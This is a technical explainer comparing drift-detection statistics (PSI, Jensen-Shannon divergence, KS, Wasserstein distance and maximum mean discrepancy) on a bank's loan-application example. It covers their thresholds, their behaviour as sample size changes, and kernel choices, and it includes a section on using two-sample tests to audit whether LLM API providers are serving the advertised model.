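To check the formulas, Karasan and Hekimoğlu simulated 10,000 pairs of unshifted samples with ten bins and, by their description, 500 observations in each sample. PSI averaged 0.0183 and JSD 0.0023, close to their theoretical values of 0.0180 and 0.0023. But those theoretical values are for samples of 1,000, and the formula gives a PSI of 0.036 for samples of 500, so the stated sample size is probably a misprint. The one-eighth ratio of JSD to PSI held throughout the distribution. A KS test of PSI's fit to the chi-square distribution gave a p-value of 0.030, a misfit at the 5% level, but the largest gap between the two distributions was only 0.0145.

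They then measured false positive rates with two samples from N(0,1), and power with one sample from N(0,1) and the other from N(0.25,1), a slightly larger shift than in the running example. With equal sample sizes, the results were:

| Observations in each sample | False positives, PSI | False positives, JSD | Power, PSI | Power, JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% | 27.3% |
| 400 | 4.4% | 3.4% | 56.5% | 55.4% |
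| 600 | 4.3% | 3.6% | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| 800 | 4.4% | 3.6% | 84.3% | 83.9% |
| 1,000 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 96.5% | 96.6% |

Karasan and Hekimoğlu conclude that JSD controls false alarms better than PSI but has somewhat less power when samples are small. The table supports only part of this. JSD raises fewer false alarms, but PSI's false positive rate is closer to the intended 5% at every sample size shown. JSD does better in some comparisons between samples of unequal size. With 200 reference observations and 1,000 current ones, for example, PSI's false positive rate rises to 6.4% while JSD's stays at 4.3%.

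The gap in power at 200 observations, 32% against 27%, probably comes mostly from the thresholds rather than the statistics themselves. The threshold for PSI was in effect looser, since PSI also raised more false alarms. The difference in false alarm rates would account for about four of the five percentage points, according to the large-sample formula with ten bins. Setting both thresholds by permutation would remove that difference. The power figures also contain some unexplained noise. For every size of the first sample, power falls when the second grows from 600 to 800, in one case from 94% to 88%, although more data should make a shift easier to detect.

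Karasan and Hekimoğlu print a 5% critical value of 0.0991 for PSI with 1,000 borrowers and ten bins, but their own formula gives 0.034. The discrepancy doesn't change their conclusion, because the default-risk models they compare differ by PSIs of 0.28 to 1.94, well above both values.

### PSI and JSD on the running example

For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the KL divergence in each direction is half the square of the shift in the mean, measured in standard deviations. PSI adds the two directions, so for N(0,1) against N(0.2,1) it is 0.2² = 0.04 with very fine bins. With ten bins that hold equal shares of the reference distribution, PSI is 0.038, because coarser binning loses a little of the difference. JSD is about 0.005, and the Jensen-Shannon distance is about 0.07.

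In an average week, the bank would measure a PSI of about 0.05, because chance adds about 0.012 to the 0.038. That is well above the calibrated threshold of 0.022 but only half the traditional cut-off of 0.1.

Because of the square in the formula, PSI violates the triangle inequality, which every true distance satisfies, including the Jensen-Shannon distance. If the mean age rises from 40 to 42 one year and to 44 the next, each year's PSI against the year before is 0.04, but the PSI over both years is 0.4² = 0.16, which is more than the sum of the yearly values, 0.08. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* states that its version of the index satisfies the inequality, but in large samples that version is almost identical to PSI and fails in the same way.

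### Where 0.1 and 0.25 come from

The statistician Harold Jeffreys introduced the sum of the two KL divergences in the 1940s, and E. M. Lewis named it the "population stability index" in a 1994 introduction to credit scoring, according to *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023). Lewis also supplied the cut-offs. The bank need do nothing if the index is below 0.10, should investigate if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25. Lewis didn't derive these numbers from a false positive rate or from a shift of any particular size.

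The rule spread through textbooks on credit scorecards, the models that turn an applicant's attributes into a credit score. Pruitt (2010), who built a PSI tool at the card issuer PREMIER Bankcard, gave three reasons for needing one: changes in the business, faults in the data and the demands of regulators. A high value may lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the Federal Reserve, according to *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018). The index is still in use, and the software company MathWorks added a function for it, *risk.validation.populationStabilityIndex*, in its first release of 2026. The cut-offs vary a little between tools. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* describes a difference as moderate at 0.1 and severe at 0.2.

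For a normal distribution with fine bins, PSI reaches 0.1 when the mean moves by 0.32 standard deviations and 0.25 when it moves by 0.5 standard deviations. For the bank's applicants, these shifts correspond to rises in average age of about three and five years.

### The case against the rule

Yurdakul objects that banks apply the cut-offs without considering error rates, although PSI's distribution depends on the sample sizes and the number of bins. According to du Pisanie and colleagues, Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo later argued for replacing them with critical values from the chi-square distribution.

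The rule raises too many alarms in small samples. With ten equally likely categories, a fixed reference distribution and only 50 current borrowers, PSI averages about 0.18 when nothing has changed, which is in Lewis's middle zone. Potgieter and colleagues ran a million simulations of this case, and PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of them, compared with only 0.9% when there were 100 borrowers.

In large samples, chance alone never triggers the rule. Using ten bins, du Pisanie and Visagie simulated a million unshifted samples at each of four sizes from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and none had a PSI as high as 0.1. The cut-off is so far above the values chance produces that the rule can miss real shifts. In one simulation by du Pisanie and colleagues, with 10,000 customers in each period, about five percentage points of customers moved between categories in each of six attributes. The average default probability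 rose from 9.9% to 10.7%, but the six PSIs were between 0.008 and 0.024, so every attribute would count as stable under the rule. In another simulation, the share of applicants with no recent credit enquiries rose from 30% to 40% and the share with two fell from 20% to 10%, but the PSI was 0.095, also below the first cut-off.

The rule reserves a PSI of 0.25 for large shifts, so samples should not reach it when the true PSI is 0.1. Potgieter and colleagues go too far when they criticize the rule for this. They also simulated samples of 500 borrowers from a distribution whose true PSI against the reference was 0.1, and only 0.03% of the samples reached 0.25.

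Calibrated thresholds control the rate of false alarms, but in large samples they can flag very small shifts. With a fixed reference and ten bins, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 16.9/m, where m is the number of current applicants. For 100,000 applicants, that is 0.00017. Du Pisanie and Visagie tested a shift in which one bin's share rose from 10% to 10.5% and another's fell to 9.5%. At that sample size, the calibrated PSI detected the shift almost every time, though they expect most practitioners to consider such a population stable.

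### The Population Resemblance Statistic

Potgieter and colleagues try to build a tolerance for small shifts into the test itself. Their Population Resemblance Statistic (PRS) treats the reference shares as fixed and uses the sum that approximates PSI:

PRS = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ

PRS is Pearson's chi-square statistic divided by the number of current observations. Its null hypothesis allows each category's share to differ from the reference by up to a tolerance δ, whereas Pearson's test assumes no change. PRS then follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, which describes the statistic when a real shift is present. Potgieter and colleagues use this distribution to set two cut-offs, one for amber and one for red. In their examples, no more than about 5% of samples should reach the red zone while every share stays within δ. If the shares have moved by 2δ, about 90% should reach at least amber.

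One example has 50 borrowers in five categories, with ten expected in each. The tolerance is about two borrowers per category, amber starts at 0.074 and red at 0.257. The observed counts are 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14. Then

PRS = (64 + 1 + 4 + 9 + 16)/(10 × 50) = 0.188,

which is amber. PSI is 0.310, which is red under Lewis's rule, and the first category alone contributes 83% of it. If a single borrower moved from the second category to the first, making the counts 3, 8, 12, 13 and 14, PSI would drop to 0.227 and turn amber. PRS would change only from 0.188 to 0.164. An ordinary chi-square test of the original counts has a p-value of 0.052, so amber seems a reasonable verdict.

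PRS is less convincing for large portfolios. Potgieter and colleagues recommend making the tolerance δ proportional to the standard error of a category's share, so it shrinks as the sample grows. With ten bins and their settings, the cut-offs are about 15.3/m and 24.4/m for any sample size m, the same as those of an ordinary chi-square test with false positive rates of about 8% and 0.4%. In their example with 10,000 borrowers in 20 categories, one population is rated red at a PSI of 0.0045. The procedure can therefore still flag very small shifts in large samples, which the tolerance was meant to prevent.

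Using a tolerance that stays the same at every sample size would avoid this. Du Pisanie and Visagie suggest one for a different statistic, the largest relative change in any bin's share. With a tolerance of 20%, they put the critical value at 27% for 10,000 customers and 21% for a million, so it falls towards the tolerance rather than zero as the sample grows. However, the statistic is sensitive to chance changes in small categories. Du Pisanie and colleagues found that it exceeded 20% for an income variable whose distribution had not changed, because a band with about 3% of customers had grown by 0.7 percentage points by chance.

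### The case for fixed cut-offs

Practitioners argue for a fixed cut-off because, with enough data, even a trivial change is statistically significant, as with the one-point rise in renters. Banks often score millions of customers a month, as du Pisanie and colleagues note, so they would get significant results constantly. A fixed cut-off on PSI is based on the size of the change instead. PSI also needs only the share in each bin, so it works when the original records are no longer available.

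Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, make the same case with US cancer statistics, which cover more than 240,000 patients a year. Chi-square tests found significant differences between most pairs of years, even after a strict correction for multiple testing, but a standard effect size measure never exceeded 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. PSI appeared to separate important changes from trivial ones. It was small for consecutive years but reached 2.96 when patients' ages in 2000 were compared with those in 2016.

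That figure is a hundred times too large. Lu and colleagues put percentages into the formula instead of fractions, so 13.6% went in as 13.6 rather than 0.136. The correct value is 0.0296. It was the largest PSI in their study, so none of their comparisons reaches 0.1. Yet the share of patients aged 60 to 69 rose from 25% in 2000 to 30% in 2016, which could matter to a model that depends on age. The corrected data still support measuring the size of a change in large samples, but they don't support 0.1 as the threshold.

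*Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* advises against any common cut-off, because the same shift can matter a lot for one variable or model and very little for another. Minitab similarly recommends adjusting the thresholds according to how well they correspond to the model's performance. It also suggests that larger samples may need larger thresholds because PSI tends to increase with sample size. With a fixed set of bins, however, PSI tends to fall as the samples grow, because chance adds about (B − 1)·(1/n + 1/m) to it. A bank that sets its own cut-off can use this formula to check that its samples are large enough. With 800 current applications and ten bins, the noise averages 0.012, so a cut-off of 0.05 is workable. With 100 applications, the noise averages 0.09, and the same cut-off would raise an alarm in most weeks even without any shift.

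## How does maximum mean discrepancy work?

PSI and JSD compare the share of observations in each bin, while the KS statistic and the Wasserstein distance need values that have an order. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs only a kernel, which is a rule that scores how similar two observations are, so it can compare whole loan applications, images or texts. If nothing has changed, a reference applicant and a current applicant are on average as similar as two applicants from the same period. MMD measures how much less similar they are after a shift.

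For numbers, the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/(2σ²))

The similarity is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. With a bandwidth of 10 years, two applicants five years apart have a similarity of 0.88, and two applicants 30 years apart have a similarity of 0.01. For records with several columns, the sum of the squared differences over all columns replaces (x − y)².

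Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the formula

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2·E k(x, y),

where E stands for an average, x and x′ are two independent draws from the reference distribution, and y and y′ are two from the current one. The first two terms are the similarity within each distribution, and the last is twice the similarity between them.

### A worked example

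Take the six ages from the permutation example, 31, 34 and 40 in the reference sample and 45, 52 and 58 in the current one. With a bandwidth of 10 years, the kernel gives these similarities:

| | 31 | 34 | 40 | 45 | 52 | 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 34 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 45 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
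| 52 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 58 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 1 |

The three reference pairs have an average similarity of 0.82, the three current pairs 0.68, and the nine mixed pairs 0.32. The estimate of MMD² is therefore 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.86.

This calculation skips the diagonal of the table, because everyone is perfectly similar to themselves whether or not the population has shifted. Written out for n reference and m current observations, it is

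MMD²ᵤ = Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)/(n(n−1)) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ)/(m(m−1)) − 2·Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)/(nm).

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples equals the true MMD². It must sometimes be negative to average zero when nothing has changed. If the reference sample were 31, 40 and 52 and the current one 34, 45 and 58, the estimate would be −0.37. The average estimate over all 20 ways of splitting these six people into two groups of three is exactly zero. A version that includes the diagonal is never negative but is too high on average, and gives 1.03 for the actual split.

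### What different kernels can detect

A kernel in effect turns each observation into a list of features, and k(x, y) is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. MMD is the distance between the two samples' average features. With k(x, y) = xy, the only feature is x, so MMD is the difference between the means and misses any change in spread. A kernel that adds x² as a feature also detects a change in variance. But as Gretton and colleagues note, it cannot distinguish two distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are.

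With a characteristic kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) also lists the inverse multiquadric and Matérn kernels as characteristic. A test based on such a kernel will detect any fixed difference with enough data.

The "maximum" in the name comes from another definition of the same quantity. Any function f of an observation has an average in each sample, and MMD is the largest difference between these two averages when f ranges over a set of smooth functions that depends on the kernel. Using step functions instead gives the KS statistic D, and using functions with a slope of at most 1 gives the Wasserstein distance W1.

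For MMD, the best f at any age t is proportional to t's average similarity to the reference sample minus its average similarity to the current sample. In the example, this difference is 0.63 at age 35 and −0.68 at age 55, so the bank can see that applicants in their thirties have become rarer and those in their fifties more common.

### The test, step by step

1. Divide each column by its standard deviation in the pooled data, so that units don't matter.
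2. Choose the bandwidth, for example the median distance between two observations in the pool.
3. Compute the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between all n + m observations.
4. Calculate MMD² from the matrix.
5. Run a permutation test, recalculating MMD² from the same matrix for each shuffle, and read off the p-value.

Shuffling changes only which entries of the matrix go into which average, so the software computes the similarities once. Steps 1 and 2 use the pooled data, which shuffling doesn't affect, so the test stays valid. In the example, the actual split has the largest MMD² of all 20 splits, tied with the split that swaps the two samples, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.1, the same as for the difference in means.

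Gretton and colleagues also derived thresholds that hold for every distribution and need no resampling. When they tested these thresholds on four data sets of neural recordings and gene activity, one never detected a difference. Thresholds from resampling missed at most 3.3% of the differences in the same data.

### MMD on the running example

For N(0,1) against N(0.2,1) and a bandwidth of one standard deviation, the kernel is k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2). The difference between two normal variables is also normal, and for a normal variable with mean μ and variance s²,

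E exp(−D²/2) = exp(−μ²/(2(1 + s²)))/√(1 + s²), where D is the difference.

Two applicants from the same period differ by 0 on average, with variance 1 + 1 = 2, so their average similarity is 1/√3 = 0.5774. For two applicants from different periods the variance is also 2 but the mean difference is 0.2, which lowers the average similarity to 0.5774 × exp(−0.04/6) = 0.5735. Then

MMD² = (2/√3)·(1 − exp(−0.04/6)) ≈ 0.0077.

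That value is small, but it is larger than chance alone would usually produce. With the bank's 20,000 reference applications and 800 current ones, the threshold for a 5% test is about 0.001, according to large-sample theory. Some papers and software use "MMD" for the distance, here 0.088, and others use it for the square of the distance.

The value of MMD² also depends on the kernel's bandwidth. For the same shift, it is 0.0014 with a bandwidth of 0.1 standard deviations and 0.0004 with a bandwidth of 10. A fixed cut-off like PSI's would therefore make little sense for MMD unless the kernel were fixed too.

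### Choosing the bandwidth

A bandwidth σ that is near zero or very large makes MMD useless for a general comparison. When σ is near zero, only exact duplicates count as similar. When σ is very large, all observations look almost equally similar, and MMD² shrinks to roughly the squared difference in means divided by σ². As a compromise, Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between pooled observations, a rule known as the median heuristic. This gives a bandwidth of 12 years for the six ages and about 0.95 standard deviations for the running example.

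Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, consider the heuristic a safe choice in many circumstances but note that little theory explains why. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) compares it with five fixed bandwidths from 0.1 to 10 in a related kernel test. The median heuristic did about as well as the best fixed bandwidth, and the two extremes had noticeably less power. All six kept the false positive rate close to 5%, so a poor bandwidth leads to missed shifts rather than extra false alarms.

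The median heuristic works poorly when the change is much finer than the typical distance between observations. Suppose a faulty form starts rounding every applicant's age to the nearest multiple of five. With a bandwidth of 10 years, MMD² is about 0.00002, far below the threshold of 0.001, because rounding changes no age by more than a few years. With a bandwidth of one year, MMD² is about 0.07, and the bank would detect the change immediately.

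Unscaled columns cause a worse failure. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) shows that the heuristic sets σ² to roughly twice the sum of the columns' variances, so the column with the largest numbers determines the bandwidth. If the bank compares age, with a standard deviation of 10 years, and income, with a standard deviation of $30,000, the median distance is about 28,600, almost all of it from income. If every applicant were 30 years older and incomes stayed the same, MMD² would rise by less than 0.000001. It typically varies by about 0.0005 by chance, so the test would miss the change.

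Dividing each column by its standard deviation fixes this. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) similarly gives each column its own scale, computed from the pooled sample. Scaling does not prevent the loss of power in high dimensions that *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) describes.

### Making the test faster

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of observations, and so does the memory needed to store the full kernel matrix. The bank's 20,800 applications form 216 million pairs, and the matrix takes about 3.5 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry.

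The simplest remedy is to use fewer reference applications. Using 2,000 instead of 20,000 reduces the number of pairs to 3.9 million. Chance variation in MMD² rises by only about a third, since most of that variation comes from the 800 current applications.

Gretton and colleagues describe another estimator that uses each observation only once, so its computing time grows in proportion to the sample size. It needs far more data for the same power, but on three of their four data sets it reached a given error rate with much less computation. It therefore suits problems where data are plentiful but computing time is limited.

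Random Fourier features take a different route, using the fact that the Gaussian kernel is an average of cosine waves:

k(x, y) = E cos(w(x − y)), where w is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/σ.

Since cos(w(x − y)) = cos(wx)·cos(wy) + sin(wx)·sin(wy), each wave splits into factors that depend only on x or only on y, so the software doesn't have to compare x and y directly. It draws R random frequencies w and computes cos(wx) and sin(wx) for every observation and frequency. It then averages them within each sample, adds up the squared differences between the two sets of averages and divides by R. The result approximates the version of MMD² that includes the diagonal.

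With 500 frequencies, the bank needs about 10 million frequency-by-application calculations instead of 216 million comparisons, and doubling the samples only doubles the work. It can also store the reference averages and reuse them every week. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) gives a running time proportional to the number of observations, frequencies and columns.

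If the test uses too few frequencies, it may miss differences that appear only at other frequencies. But in *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features* (2025), a refined kernel test with random features lost only a little power in most of the experiments.

### Learned kernels

A Gaussian kernel treats every region and direction of the data alike. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, illustrate the problem this causes with artificial data in nine clusters. The clusters have the same centres in both samples, but they are round in one and stretched in the other. The direction of the stretch varies from cluster to cluster, so no single bandwidth suits all nine.

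Their solution is to train a neural network φ that extracts features, and to compare observations by those features as well as by their raw values:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε)·κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε]·q(x, y),

where κ and q are Gaussian kernels and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The small contribution from ε keeps the kernel characteristic even if the network learns poor features. Training maximizes MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which in large samples amounts to maximizing power.

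If the network were trained on the same data used in the test, it could fit chance differences between the samples, and the test could falsely indicate a shift. Liu and colleagues therefore split both samples, train the network on one part and run the permutation test on the other. This leaves less data for the test. If the bank used half of its 800 weekly applications for training, only 400 would remain.

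How much a learned kernel improves the test's power depends on the data. With 400 real images of handwritten digits and 400 from an image generator, the learned kernel had a power of 99.6%, against 36.3% for a Gaussian kernel with an optimized bandwidth. When the test compared the CIFAR-10 photo collection with a later attempt to replicate its test set, the figures were 74.4% and 31.6%. But on four-column data from particle physics, with 3,000 observations per sample, they were 40.3% and 37.6%. A learned kernel may not be worth the effort for a table with a handful of numerical columns.

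Liu and colleagues also connect MMD to a popular alternative, which trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart and checks whether its accuracy on new data is above 50%. This is equivalent to MMD with a kernel that counts two observations as similar only if the classifier assigns both to the first sample. This kernel ignores how confident the classifier is. Across four data sets, the learned kernel had an average power of 76%, compared with 55% for the classifier test.

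### Combining several kernels

Instead of learning one kernel, a test can try several bandwidths, but keeping the smallest p-value would raise too many false alarms. MMDAgg, which Schrab and colleagues published in 2023, makes each test stricter and uses resampling to find how strict the tests must be for the whole set to have a 5% false positive rate. It needs no training data, and on images its power is close to that of tests that use neural networks. In the rounding example, a set of bandwidths that included one year would catch the fault that the median heuristic misses.

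Using more kernels does not always help. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DUAL*, found that some sets of five kernels had more power than the full set of 20 they came from. Kernels with similar bandwidths are largely redundant, and weak ones add noise.

The DUAL method trains a small set of kernels on half the data, rewarding kernels that detect the difference and penalizing overlap between them. On the other half, it keeps only the components of the combined statistic whose signs match those from training. Without a shift, the signs match about half the time, which roughly halves the alarm threshold. With a real shift and enough data, the signs of the informative components nearly always match, so dropping the other components barely reduces the statistic.

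Zhou and colleagues compared DUAL with MMDAgg and a similar test, MMD-FUSE, on the nine-cluster data. All three had the same total amount of data.

| Pairs of observations | MMDAgg | MMD-FUSE | DUAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.4% | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 27.0% | 34.6% | 45.4% |
| 200 | 76.4% | 86.3% | 91.5% |
| 300 | 98.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Zhou and colleagues write that DUAL has the highest power in every case, but in these results MMD-FUSE is slightly ahead with 50 pairs. The starting bandwidths mattered more than the choice of method. When they drew the starting bandwidths at random instead of basing them on the distances in the data, MMDAgg's power with 200 pairs fell from 76% to 41%, and DUAL's fell from 92% to 59%.

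DUAL trains quickly on small problems, but on the largest image samples its training took 22 seconds per test, compared with 1.6 seconds in total for MMDAgg.

### Comparing texts: which model is this service running?

MMD works on any objects for which you can define a kernel. Gretton and colleagues applied it to proteins represented as graphs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies it to text from language models.

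Many companies sell API access to the same open models, such as Meta's Llama. To save money, a company may quantize the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision. It may also fine-tune the model or add a hidden watermark to the text, and customers may never learn of these changes. Gao and colleagues test whether a reference sample of replies from the weights Meta published and a current sample from the API come from the same distribution. A customer can also use the API's earlier replies as the reference sample, to check whether the service has changed over time.

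Their kernel is zero for replies to different prompts. For two replies to the same prompt, it counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word). If each word is one token, "The bank was founded in London" and "The bank was established in London" match at five of six positions.

This kernel is not characteristic. Its features record which token stands at each position, so MMD compares only how often each token appears there and misses changes in how tokens combine. A kernel that scores 1 for identical replies and 0 for all others is characteristic, but a small sample of long replies may contain no two identical ones, in which case every pair scores 0 and MMD cannot detect a difference. In the experiments, the position-matching kernel needed the fewest replies.

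Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and capped replies at 50 tokens. With an average of 10 replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It was much weaker at detecting models that used 16-bit weights instead of the full 32-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 training examples.

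The study then tested 31 API endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Because running a model at 16 bits is common, an endpoint failed only if its replies differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Eleven of the 31 failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A large distance does not necessarily mean worse answers. On a programming task, MMD explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

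*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that the test's power against quantized versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than its false positive rate. The test could also raise false alarms when companies used different software to run the same model.

A company can make detection harder still by using a cheaper model for only some requests. If the cheaper model handles a share s of requests, the average features move only a fraction s of the way towards that model's, so MMD² is s² times what it would be if the company switched every request. Switching 20% of requests gives only 4% of the MMD² of a full switch.

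Newer audits address this with other statistics. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requests one reply per prompt and ranks each reply relative to a reference model that the auditor runs locally. Its prompts look like ordinary traffic, so a dishonest company cannot recognize the audit and send it to the real model.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses likelihoods from a local copy of the model and widens the null hypothesis to cover the many legitimate ways of running the model. The test stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints, and it took a few hundred queries to detect substitution in 10% of requests.

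## How does sample size change the verdict?

The same shift can trigger one monitor but not another, often depending on the number of observations. The table below lists the running example's values and the default alarm rules from Evidently AI's documentation. The last column gives the rise in applicants' average age that would trigger each rule in very large samples, assuming a standard deviation of ten years.

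| Statistic | N(0,1) against N(0.2,1) | Default alarm | Rise in average age that triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS statistic D | 0.080 | p < 0.05 | depends on sample size |
| PSI, ten bins | 0.038 | 0.1 | 3.2 years |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, ten bins | 0.069 | 0.1 | 2.9 years |
| Normalised W1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 year |
| MMD², bandwidth of one standard deviation | 0.0077 | p < 0.05 | depends on sample size |

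Three of the statistics have a fixed cut-off of 0.1, and only the Wasserstein distance exceeds it. A bank that switched from PSI to the normalised Wasserstein distance and kept the same cut-off would make its monitor about three times as sensitive to a change in the mean.

The rise needed to trigger the KS rule depends on sample size. With n observations in each sample, the threshold for D is 1.36·√(2/n), which falls to the example's D of 0.080 at about 580 observations. With 1,000 in each sample, a rise of 1.5 years reaches the threshold. With 100,000, a rise of eight weeks is enough, and with a million, two and a half weeks.

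The MMD threshold also shrinks as the samples grow, and it falls to the example's MMD² at about 200 observations per sample. The estimate of MMD² is unbiased, so at that size it exceeds the threshold about half the time. At 580 observations, the KS test detects the shift more than half the time, because chance inflates the observed D. MMD therefore needs more than a third as much data as the KS test to detect the shift half the time.

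### How large are the statistics when nothing has changed?

In small samples, the problem is the fixed cut-offs. Suppose both samples have n observations and come from the same normal distribution. With ten bins, the chi-square approximation gives an average PSI of 9 × 2/n = 18/n. JSD is an eighth of that, 2.25/n, so a typical Jensen-Shannon distance is √(2.25/n), or 1.5/√n.

For W1, start with the gap between the two samples' CDFs at a single value x. It is approximately normal, with mean zero and variance 2Φ(x)(1 − Φ(x))/n. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Adding up these averages over all x gives

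average W1 ≈ (2/√π)·∫√(Φ(x)(1 − Φ(x))) dx/√n ≈ 1.13 × 1.61/√n ≈ 1.8/√n.

Setting the three expressions equal to 0.1 gives sample sizes of 180 for PSI, 225 for the Jensen-Shannon distance and about 330 for W1. In smaller samples, a typical value exceeds the cut-off even when the distribution has not shifted.

| Observations per sample | 5% threshold for D | PSI, no shift | PSI, running example | JS distance, no shift | JS distance, running example | W1, no shift |
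|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.192 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.136 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.086 | 0.036 | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.018 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.084 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.018 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.038 | 0.005 | 0.069 | 0.006 |

A larger sample makes a test more likely to detect a real shift, but it can therefore make a fixed cut-off less likely to raise an alarm. In the running example, PSI averages 0.13 with 200 observations per sample and usually raises an alarm. With 1,000 it averages 0.056 and usually doesn't, although the larger samples are much better evidence that the shift is real. The alarm at 200 is weak evidence of a shift, since PSI reaches 0.1 in about 35% of unshifted pairs of that size and the Jensen-Shannon distance does so in 53%. With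 500 observations per sample, these rates fall to 0.3% and 1.8%.

When there is no shift, W1 shrinks more slowly than PSI, in proportion to 1/√n rather than 1/n, so its false alarms persist at larger sample sizes. W1 is never smaller than the difference between the two means, which puts a lower bound on its false alarm rate. With 1,000 observations in each sample, the difference in means has a standard error of 0.045 standard deviations and exceeds 0.1 in 2.5% of unshifted pairs, so the normalised W1 must exceed 0.1 at least that often. PSI almost never exceeds 0.1 at that sample size.

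### Evidently AI's experiment

The best-known practical comparison is an experiment on large samples by Evidently AI, a tool maker, which published it in 2022 and updated the page in 2025. It used three numerical features from public data sets: one with several peaks, one with a long right tail and one with outliers. In each run, the experimenters drew two samples of equal size and raised every value in one by a fixed percentage of the feature's mean.

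The first experiment fixed the shift at 0.5% and varied the sample size from 1,000 to 1,000,000, with a hundred runs for each setting. The KS test detected the shift once the samples had more than about 100,000 observations. PSI, with a cut-off of 0.1, did not detect it at any sample size. The normalised Wasserstein distance was too high in the smaller samples and stabilised above 100,000 observations.

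The next experiment used samples of 100,000 and shifts of 1% to 20%. The KS test's p-value was close to zero at a 1% shift, while PSI flagged only shifts above 10%. The Jensen-Shannon distance was slightly more sensitive than PSI, and the Wasserstein distance fell between PSI and the KS test. When only a fifth of the observations were shifted, the KS test still detected a 5% shift, but PSI might detect only very large changes, such as a 100% shift.

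These results agree well with the formulas. For the bank's applicants, with a mean age of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, a 0.5% shift is 0.2 years, or 0.02 standard deviations. This gives a D of 0.008, which reaches the KS threshold at about 58,000 observations per sample. PSI is 0.075 for a 7% shift and 0.15 for a 10% shift, so it crosses the 0.1 cut-off between the two. Shifting only a fifth of the applicants divides D and W1 by five. For small shifts, PSI falls by a factor of about 25, because it depends on the squares of the changes in the bins' shares.

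The percentages don't carry over to other features, because each shift in the experiment was a percentage of the feature's mean. If the applicants' ages had a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10, the 10% shift would give a PSI of only 0.04.

In Evidently AI's experiment, sample size changes the PSI, KL and Jensen-Shannon scores but not the verdicts. Evidently AI concludes more broadly that PSI "returns the same result regardless of the sample size", and that the KL and Jensen-Shannon scores don't depend on sample size either, since they compare histograms. With the 0.5% shift in ages and ten bins, PSI averages about 0.018 in samples of 1,000 and 0.0006 in samples of 100,000. Both values are below the alarm threshold of 0.1. Chance alone brings a ten-bin PSI to 0.1 in samples of 180, but the experiment started at 1,000. With 51 bins, chance would bring PSI to 0.1 even in samples of 1,000.

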